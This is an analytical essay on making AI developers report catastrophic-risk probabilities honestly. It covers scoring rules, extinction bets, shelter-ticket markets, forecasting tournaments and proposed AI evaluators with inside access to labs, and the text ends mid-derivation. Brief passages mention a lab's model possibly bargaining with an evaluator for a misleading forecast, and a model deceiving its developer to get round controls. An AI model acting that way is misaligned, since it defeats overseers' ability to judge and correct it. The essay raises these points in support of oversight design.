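# Making it pay for AI developers to report catastrophic risk honestly

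## Why a developer's risk figure may not be honest, and how payment can change that

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These models might help someone build a biological weapon, or might sabotage the organisations that come to rely on them. A developer can estimate the probability that a defined catastrophe of this kind will happen. Regulators, insurers and the public can use that estimate, but the developer, which is best placed to make it, usually gains when it is low.

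In the 1950s, meteorologists addressed a simpler version of this problem by devising payment formulas under which a forecaster earns the most, on average, by reporting what they truly believe (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). These formulas belong to the wider field of mechanism design, which Neyman (2024) describes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* as designing systems of self-interested agents so that good outcomes result. Proposals to apply mechanism design to AI developers include bets, fees, bonds, insurance and damages. All are meant to make it profitable for developers to report risk honestly.

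### What a risk figure has to specify

A figure such as "a 1% risk of catastrophe" is usable only if it specifies the event, its severity, the period and the model's role. For example, a developer might estimate a 1% probability (an invented number) that, within twelve months of the public release of model M, a single biological attack kills 50 or more people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and that the attack would have failed without M's help. The severity threshold follows California's frontier AI bill, as the Kiowa County Press reported it while the state Assembly was considering it. The condition about M's help matters most, because without it the figure would include attacks that would have succeeded anyway, but it is also the hardest to judge afterwards. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes forecasts close to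 this form, such as the probability of a biological disaster given deployment, at horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

Developers published a lot about catastrophic risk in 2026, but almost no probabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit model evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with a published safety policy. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger of sabotage by the company's models "very low but not negligible", and the August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) again used grades such as "low" and "very unlikely". OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That finding concerns a threshold and gives no probability. California and New York require developers to publish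 test summaries, a safety framework and "system cards" on each model's capabilities and risks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out, but none of these duties requires a probability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does call for an estimate of probability and severity, but it accepts a verbal grade. Law and company practice are similar because the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

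Any scheme that pays developers for accuracy must first get a number from them, because a verbal rating can't be scored. If an attack follows a rating of "very low", the developer can reply that unlikely things happen, and no one can work out how wrong the rating was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". He also quotes Anthropic as having no consensus on a specific likelihood for the danger of AI automating research. That may well be candid, but it is hard to square with Anthropic's web page, which says its Risk Reports "quantify risk".

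### The developer's position

Developers hold most of the evidence about the risks of their own systems. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that developers have significant access to safety-critical information, and ask how to get it to governments and the public. Outside review only partly solves this problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's own report when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing.

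A developer also gains financially from reporting a low figure, whether or not it is accurate. This gain is the developer's outside stake, and it grew in 2026. In June, according to the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which amounted to a licensing scheme. Anthropic's own proposal for federal law, published the same month, would make developers answer to an agency with authority to act on their findings (Anthropic, 2026). The more a regulator can do in response to a high figure, the more a developer gains by avoiding one. Competition adds to the incentive, because rivals can go ahead with their launches while a company delays its own.

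Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it. A company that causes a pandemic loses its business at worst, because courts cannot collect more than it owns.

None of this proves that any developer lies. Anthropic raised its own misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, and thezvi, a severe critic of its reasoning, credits it with disclosing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same policy says outside reviewers should have incentives to be candid, and rules out teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and companies like it. Any developer reviewing itself, including Anthropic, would fail that test.

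### Lying, not looking, and honest error

A developer's reported risk can be too low because the developer lies, for example by stating 5% when it believes the risk is 20%. The developer may also not have looked hard enough, since a company that never runs a test that might reveal danger can report a low figure without lying. Or it may look hard, report what it believes, and still be wrong.

Outsiders seldom know which of these they are seeing. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, draws on Anthropic's own account of incidents during its model evaluations. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so it seems Anthropic had not been looking before then. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon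 filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse disclosed in the August report, which also downgraded a safety verdict from February. The February verdict may have rested on too little checking or on a sincere misjudgment, and the public record does not show which. Weak analysis is just as hard to interpret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for that danger, and faulted the rigour of the argument.

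Payment can address only lying and low effort. A company that sincerely believes the risk is 1% when the evidence warrants 10% will report 1% under even the best payment formula. Repeated scoring may eventually expose the mistake, but it doesn't improve the estimate the company reports today.

### Formulas that reward the truth

Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible when a party does best by reporting what it believes. The basic tool for probability forecasts is the proper scoring rule, a formula that sets the forecaster's pay by comparing the forecast with the outcome. The forecaster's expected pay is highest when it reports the probability it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives lower expected pay.

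Write r for the reported probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, pays

S = 1 − (r − x)².

A forecaster whose true belief is p expects to receive p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

expected S = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster's report, r, appears only in the last term, which is zero if the report is honest (r = p) and otherwise costs the forecaster the square of the difference between r and p.

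The logarithmic rule pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not. These amounts are never positive, so in practice the payer adds a fixed sum. Without that sum, expected pay is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so an honest report again maximizes expected pay.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. For example, a regulator might pay 1 − |r − x|, deducting the distance between the forecast r and the outcome x. The table compares the three rules for a developer that believes the risk is 20% and is considering reporting 5%.

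| Rule | Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 20% | 0.360 | 0.960 | 0.840 |
| Quadratic | 5% | 0.098 | 0.998 | 0.818 |
| Logarithmic | 20% | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.500 |
| Logarithmic | 5% | −2.996 | −0.051 | −0.640 |
| Distance | 20% | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Distance | 5% | 0.050 | 0.950 | 0.770 |

Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the false report scores lower than the honest one. Under the distance rule it scores higher, and a report of zero scores higher still, at 0.80. A regulator using the distance rule would therefore give every developer who believes the risk is below 50% an incentive to report zero.

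Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was improper, because in some situations a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a much higher probability. Even with a proper scoring rule, a prize for the best forecaster can encourage misreporting. Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters who believe an event has a probability of 0.8 and 0.9, with a single prize for the better quadratic score. If both report honestly, the one at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 0.9 while the other stays honest, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. A regulator that favoured whichever AI company forecast best would give companies the same incentive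 to misreport.

The choice between the two proper rules matters for catastrophes because the probabilities are small. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1% but reports 0.1%, a tenfold understatement. Under the quadratic rule, it expects to lose $81 of a full payment of $1 million. Under the logarithmic rule, with $1 million per unit of score, it expects to lose about $14,000. A drawback of the logarithmic rule is that a developer that reports zero risk owes an infinite sum if the event happens.

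### Paying for the work as well as the truth

A proper scoring rule rewards a developer for reporting what it believes, but that belief may rest on very little evidence. Liu and Saona (2026) point out in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that a forecaster has no reason to do research that costs more than it adds to expected pay.

Suppose a developer believes the risk is 20%, and a month of testing would change that estimate to either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. Testing would raise its expected quadratic score from 0.84 to 0.8625. If the full payment is $1 million, that increase is worth $22,500, which would pay for little work at a frontier laboratory.

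Some proper rules give a stronger incentive to investigate. Liu and Saona show that when payments have a floor and a ceiling, the strongest incentive can come from a rule that treats all reports on the same side of the starting belief alike. In the example, a report below 20% could earn 1 if the event does not happen and nothing if it does, while a report above 20% could earn 1 if the event happens and 0.75 if it does not. The month of testing is then worth about $94,000, roughly four times as much as before. However, the regulator gets less detail, because a developer that believes 5% no longer has any reason to report 5% rather than 15%.

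### What the formulas take for granted

The proofs of honesty rest on four assumptions, and every scheme for AI developers strains at least one of them.

These payment rules assume a risk-neutral forecaster, who cares only about average pay. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid up to 100 under a quadratic rule. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while reporting 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50% to get the certain 75. Risk aversion always pushes reports towards 50%, so a risk-averse developer would overstate the chance of a rare catastrophe, which is less worrying than understating it. A known fix is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. Anyone who wants the prize then wants the highest chance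 of winning it, however they feel about risk.

They also assume that somebody observes the outcome. Until a question resolves, x has no value, so there is no score to pay. Even after a visible disaster, x can remain in dispute if the answer depends on whether the attackers could have caused it without the model.

The forecaster must have no stake in the report beyond the score. In the table, lying cost the developer 0.0225 of the quadratic payment. If reporting 5% also wins permission to launch a product and reporting 20% does not, the payment has to be very large for that loss to deter lying.

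Finally, the forecaster must have no control over the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen mention Ebola forecasts, which can change the public response and therefore the number of deaths. An AI developer has far more direct control. For example, it might forecast the theft of a model's weights, the files that hold everything the model has learned. If it reports a 20% chance, the quadratic rule pays it 0.96 when no theft comes to light and 0.36 when one does. That gives it a reason to guard the weights well, and an equally good reason to keep quiet about a theft. A developer that reported 80% would face the opposite payments, and would earn more by guarding the weights poorly.

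## Extinction forecasts, which no outcome can reward or punish

A scoring rule pays a developer only after someone has compared its forecast with what happened. That is possible for a theft of model weights or an attack that kills 50 people, but payment by outcome fails for human extinction in three ways. Money would be worthless after extinction, a question with no deadline can never be resolved as "no", and years without extinction give almost no evidence about whose forecast was better. Fixing one of these problems usually leaves the other two.

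### Money that arrives after the catastrophe

Suppose a developer believes that a catastrophe has probability p, and that a dollar received afterwards would be worth only a fraction w of a dollar in normal times. Under the quadratic rule, a report of r has an expected value to the developer of

V = pw[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²].

The slope of V in r is 2pw(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r. Setting it to zero gives the most profitable report:

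r = pw / (pw + 1 − p).

If money keeps its full value (w = 1), the best report is still the honest one, p. As w falls towards zero, the best report falls towards zero too.

| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe (w) | Best report at a belief of 5% | Best report at a belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.52% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

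Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule, doesn't help. The developer acts just like an honest forecaster whose belief is pw/(pw + 1 − p), so every such rule leads to the same understated figure.

A regulator could correct for w by raising the payments due after a catastrophe, but only if it knew w and w were above zero. At w = 0.1, the payments would have to be ten times as large. Because the regulator does not know w, it cannot tell whether a report of 0.5% comes from a developer that believes 5% and values money after a catastrophe at a tenth of its usual worth, or from one that believes 0.5% and values that money in full. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows this in general. When money is worth different amounts in different outcomes, a forecaster's choices among payments are consistent with any belief, given a suitable assumption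 about what the money is worth.

Tsakas offers a partial remedy. It requires an action that shifts the event's probability in a known direction, such as a donation to a candidate in an election forecast. After reporting a probability, the forecaster chooses between two coin tosses. One delivers both a cash prize and the donation, or neither, and the other delivers exactly one of the two. The choice reveals whether the forecaster overstated or understated the probability, but not by how much. This adds little for extinction forecasts, because a regulator can already guess which way the forecast is wrong.

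Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives an everyday example of the problem. A manager asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and will pay her for accuracy after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay her, so her forecast affects her pay only if the firm survives. In that case zero is the most accurate forecast, so she should report zero whatever she believes. Lehmann puts forecasts of global catastrophe in the same class.

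Lehmann notes that a proper rule stays proper when the payer checks forecasts only occasionally, because a fixed chance of checking multiplies every payment by the same constant. For example, a payer could ask for forecasts on whether ten studies will replicate and then repeat only one of them. This works as long as the chance of checking is the same whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, but after extinction that chance is zero. When the two chances differ, their ratio takes the place of w. A regulator that scored every quiet year, but only half the time in the confusion after a disaster, would get a report of 2.6% from a developer that believed 5%.

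### Questions that never close

The question "Will AI ever cause human extinction?" can't resolve "no", because however long humanity survives, extinction could still come later. So as long as humanity survives, a developer that answers 0.001% and one that answers 30% are both owed nothing for their forecasts.

Extinction forecasts could be given a deadline. If the deadline is 2100, a developer forecasting at the end of 2026 waits about 74 years to be paid. At 5% interest, $1 million due then is worth about $27,000 today, and the executives who signed the forecast will probably not be there to collect it. A twelve-month deadline shortens the wait to a year, but developers can still be paid only if extinction has not happened. Under a quadratic rule with a full payment of $1 million, a developer that reports zero risk earns the full amount in every such year, and one that reports 1% earns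 $999,900. The difference is trivial, but it always favours reporting zero, so a ranking by past scores would put the developers that reported no risk at the top.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Questions about extinction are clearly relevant but may take decades to resolve, while questions that resolve quickly have a debatable connection to extinction. They recommend asking both kinds, which is sensible for research, but a payment scheme can reward only answers that somebody can check in time.

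### How little a quiet year proves

Perhaps a regulator doesn't want to pay anyone, and only wants to learn which of two forecasters to trust. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the other at 1%. After n years without a catastrophe, the evidence favours the lower figure by a ratio of

(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ.

After ten years the ratio is about 1.09, so a regulator that initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a 52% chance of being right. The ratio takes about 331 years to reach 20, which many people would accept as fairly strong evidence. If the two forecasts were 0.01% and 0.1%, it would take about 3,300 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which nobody expects of AI.

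The best-known successes in forecasting involve much easier questions than extinction. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, defends the research that identified "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. That research asked about events that experts had put between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to improve forecasts less and less as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows where the benefit runs out. They also describe their critics' view that it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history. They reply that anyone who decides which dangers deserve attention is already relying on probabilities, stated or not. This seems to me a good defence of asking for the numbers,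 but it doesn't give a regulator a way to pay for them.

### Bets paid in advance

The best-known way round the problem is to pay the person predicting extinction before the outcome is known. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), who considers AI-driven extinction fanciful, sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects it. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the full terms, in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, a test that settles most disputes. Yudkowsky can spend the money before extinction, if it comes, and Caplan is repaid only if the world survives.

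The bet solves the problem of collecting, but it shows surprisingly little about what either man believes. Caplan's alternative was to invest the $100. Let q be his probability that the world ends, and let G be what each invested dollar grows to by 2030 after inflation. If money is useless once the world has ended, and Yudkowsky is sure to repay, then

- investing has an expected value of (1 − q) × $100 × G;
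- betting has an expected value of (1 − q) × $200.

The factor (1 − q) multiplies both, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Caplan should bet if G is below 2, which over thirteen years means a real return below about 5.5% a year. Caplan gives the same figure and describes the bet as mainly a bet on interest rates.

The same thing happens on Yudkowsky's side. Someone who expects the world to end can take out an ordinary loan, which they also won't have to repay if it does. The loan is the better deal whenever its real interest rate is below 5.5%, whether the borrower puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%.

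Belief starts to matter when the pessimist has no savings to spend and nobody else to borrow from. Suppose that a dollar now is worth v times as much to the pessimist as a dollar in a surviving 2030. With a repayment of $2 for each dollar, the bet is attractive if

v > 2(1 − p).

At v = 1, a pessimist should accept only if p is above 50%. At v = 1.5 the threshold falls to 25%, and above v = 2 even someone who sees no danger should accept. So an observer can infer the pessimist's belief from the bet only by knowing how badly the pessimist needs money now and why money later would not do.

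A larger bet shows how hard that is to know. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive when 2027 ends, they must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028, a real return of about 21% a year. Commenters objected that an ordinary loan would be much cheaper. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and could not get a bank loan, though he could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%. He also said that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than double the amount in 2028, and that his major motive was to signal how seriously he took the danger. Someone with those reasons might accept the bet at almost any p. His belief matters indirectly, since he would be unlikely to value the campaign so highly if he thought AI was safe,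 but nobody could calculate his probability from the terms.

Repayment is also hard to guarantee. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 as security, he would have had less to spend before 2028 rather than more. Without security, the optimist has to trust someone who doubts that the repayment date will arrive. Grilo needed to recover about 60% of the promised sum to profit, and he expected to, based on what he knew of Colbourn.

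Colbourn has since accepted a second bet, with Caplan. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, and that he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing this. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% would also expect a 50% chance of surviving and still owing the money.

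A regulator might try a prepaid bet, taking money from an AI developer now and returning it with interest if humanity survives. The developer would compare the interest with what it could earn elsewhere, and would reach the same decision whether it believed the risk of extinction was 0.01% or 20%.

### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson, another economist, looked for something other than money that would hold its value almost until extinction. In Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets*, he proposed selling tickets to a refuge, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power and a resident staff of survival experts. Each ticket would admit its holder for a particular period. Traders could buy and sell tickets years ahead, and a ticket's price should rise when they think a disaster is more likely in that period.

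The price would also move with interest rates and general wealth. To correct for this, Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* adds a plain hotel near each refuge, with similar living conditions but little protection. The number of hotel tickets traders will give for one refuge ticket then indicates the danger. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, or less than $14,000 per person per year. He also suggests tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, so that their prices would indicate whether the policy makes disaster more likely. Tickets could likewise be valid only if a developer releases a particular model.

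Shelter tickets have an advantage over cash because they are worth most when disaster strikes. However, *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that they work only for disasters in which shelters help, holders have time to reach them and the staff still honour tickets. The ticket price therefore depends on both the chance of disaster and the chance that the shelter saves anyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that a week in the hotel costs $1,000, buyers value their survival at $5 million, and the chance of disaster that week is 0.1%. If the shelter would save half its occupants, its protection is worth $2,500 and a refuge ticket trades for 3.5 hotel tickets. If it would save only one in twenty, the protection is worth $250 and the ratio is 1.25. The ratio would also be 1.25 if the shelter would save half its occupants but the chance of disaster were 0.01%. If the danger is an AI that could kill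 people in shelters too, the protection is worth nothing and the ticket price contains no information about the risk.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the most thorough attempt to get extinction forecasts from people with some reason to be careful. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, discussed them in teams, and could revise their figures. The long-run questions covered both extinction and catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The AI extinction question also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

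Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median answers for all causes combined:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI.

No outcome could have settled the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%, so survival is only about 1.05 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts' (0.99 against 0.94). If humanity survives, a quadratic rule with a full payment of $10,000 would pay a forecaster who said 1% only $35 more than one who said 6%. At 5% interest, that $35 was worth less than a dollar in 2022. If humanity dies out, the experts will have been closer, but nobody will be left to pay them. The organisers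 knew this, and for the long-run questions they used peer scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers.

They also paid bonuses for persuasive arguments, yet few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when any embarrassing feedback was far off. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same pattern would appear if those participants sincerely believed that the danger was decades away.

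The make-up of the groups may account for some of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk very seriously, against 9% of the superforecasters. Results so far have not shown which group to trust, since accuracy on the questions that have resolved had no correlation with long-run estimates of risk, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

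In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when researchers asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, which may explain part of the gap. One of the institute's employees, commenting on the announcement, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who were more used to such questions. Still, a developer that could choose its own format could pick the one that produces the smaller number, and no later event would expose the choice.

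### Catastrophes that leave somebody to pay

Most of the disasters that worry regulators would leave courts, banks and governments in working order, so payment by outcome fails only in part for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what a panel said in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happens, comes by 2031, so some forecasts could earn a payment fairly soon.

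The outcome would also provide more evidence. The table compares pairs of forecasts from the two studies and shows how strongly each outcome would favour one forecast over the other.

| Event | Forecasts compared | If it does not happen | If it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% and 35% | 1.7 to 1 for the lower | 1.8 to 1 for the higher |
| 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | 20% and 9% | 1.1 to 1 for the lower | 2.2 to 1 for the higher |
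| Extinction, by 2100 | 6% and 1% | 1.05 to 1 for the lower | Nobody left to compare them |

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity falls between the other two. Survivors could establish that it had happened, but money might buy much less, and courts might take years to reopen. The panel's median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If money kept half its value afterwards, a developer that believed the chance was 10% would do best to report about 5%.

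For a developer, however, w depends on its own survival as well as the world's. An event that did $100 billion of damage could bankrupt the company responsible while the rest of the economy carried on. Any payment for an accurate forecast would then go to the company's creditors, so its owners, like Lehmann's employee, would have every reason to report zero.

A regulator could avoid this problem by using funds held outside the company to pay the staff who make the forecast. They would still want money after a bankruptcy, and might want it more because they had lost their jobs. If a dollar were worth twice as much to them after a bankruptcy, a forecaster who believed the risk was 5% would do best to report about 9.5%. That figure would also be false, though it would err on the side of caution. Staff who own shares in the company would still have a reason, apart from these payments, to report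 a low risk.

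## Scoring forecasts of smaller events that can be checked

A regulator can score forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, such as a theft of model weights or a jump in a model's skill at laboratory biology, even though nobody can score a forecast of extinction. These events may be steps toward a catastrophe, so a forecaster with a good record on them might deserve some trust about the catastrophe too. Abaluck's proposal of June 2026 develops this idea for AI companies in some detail.

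### Abaluck's automated evaluators

A government agency or its contractor would build a set of forecasting programs, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently forecast the probability of particular dangerous events if a lab carried on as planned. A rule chosen in advance would combine the probabilities for the different dangers into one headline figure, perhaps by taking the highest. If that figure crossed a threshold, the lab would have to pause while people audited its safety. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves the threshold open, but says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would call for immediate action.

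Many existing proposals require a lab to act once a model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues for using forecasts because acting then may be too late, or because nobody may have been measuring the dangerous ability.

Each forecast must specify five things, as a contract on a betting site would. Abaluck's example concerns GPT-7, a future OpenAI model.

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside software developers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
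| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Geographical scope | Deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | Access to GPT-7 was a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor |

The last component is the loosest because it contains two different tests. An attack that GPT-7 only sped up might pass the second test but fail the first.

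A disaster on this scale will hardly ever happen, so the evaluators need to build their record on more frequent events. Abaluck applies the same template to "validation events", which resolve often enough to test calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it rates at 20% happen about 20% of the time. The suggested events include model release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores, security incidents short of disaster and signs that a model can replicate itself. Evaluators could also forecast how much a new model will speed up the training of other models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made one small training program run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Before anyone relied on the evaluators, they would have to show that inside access lets them beat superforecasters or prediction markets on such questions.

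This scheme scores the evaluators' forecasts. The developer must give access to its files but is never asked for a probability, and it is punished if it hides information. An evaluator has no product to launch, so it lacks the developer's main reason to report a low probability. Abaluck worries that a lab's model might bargain with an evaluator for a misleading forecast, and so proposes using several evaluators of different origins without telling labs which ones. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only their probabilities and a confidential explanation for the regulator.

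### How well AI systems forecast

The evaluators would have to be good forecasters, and the evidence about their forecasting ability changed quickly in 2026. Much of that evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs continuously. Half its questions come from prediction sites, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

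The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led AI by 0.017 points of quadratic score, equal to about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. Abaluck's analysis in June found that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction sites.

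Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute lists this weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the summer contest were still human.

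These results may make the AI systems look better than they are, because ForecastBench includes the current market price in its questions from prediction sites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. After correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9. Superforecasters also saw the prices, and they were one of only two entries that came close to showing an improvement on them.

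*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a system that searches the news and reconciles several forecasts of each event. The system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than using the market's alone.

An evaluator inside a lab would often have no market price to start from, because few people trade on whether a particular company will lose its model weights. It would instead have the lab's internal files, which may be more informative than a price. ForecastBench cannot show whether they are, which is why Abaluck's validation step matters.

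### Which events to score, and who would record them

A scoring scheme needs a list of precursor events and someone to record whether they happen. Incident-reporting laws look like a natural source. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act as they stood in April 2026. They also built their own reporting framework and applied it to ten AI incidents. The table compares some candidate precursors with their findings.

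| Precursor event | Who sees it first | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | The developer | In California, only after death, injury or property damage |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls | The developer | In California, even without harm |
| A model helps a user with a biological or chemical weapon | The developer | In the EU, only after harm |
| Many small incidents with the same cause | Several developers, each in part | Neither law adds them together |
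| A closely averted disaster | The developer or outside researchers | No binding AI rule |
| An attack that kills more than 50 people | The public | In California, if AI's role is clear |

A regulator that took its outcomes from these reports would score many forecasts wrongly. Suppose a thief steals a developer's model weights but has not yet hurt anyone. California's law doesn't require the developer to report the theft, so the developer can legally collect the payment for a year without a theft. The developer may never learn of any later harm, and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the people who could see that harm don't know about the theft.

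Some reporting systems already cover events that have caused little or no harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill, and aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame. The framework proposed by Gomez and colleagues likewise treats theft of model weights, help with weapons and loss of control as urgent before any harm appears. A scheme for scoring forecasts could use the same list. Establishing that AI contributed to an event would still be a problem. Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

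Release dates and benchmark scores are much easier to check, but they provide little information about danger. Karger and colleagues call good stand-ins for long-run outcomes "elusive". The table suggests that one reason is that the developer is usually the first, and sometimes the only one, to see the most relevant events.

### What it costs to outbid the outside stake

Suppose the regulator dispenses with evaluators and scores the developer's own forecasts of these events. The developer's figure now earns a score, but it also influences what the regulator lets the developer do. Let K be the full payment under the quadratic rule. Let G be what the developer loses, through delays and extra safeguards, as its reported risk goes from 0 to 100%, with the loss rising in proportion. A developer that believes p and reports r expects to gain

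K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²] − Gr.

The slope in r is −2K(r − p) − G. Setting it to zero gives the most profitable report:

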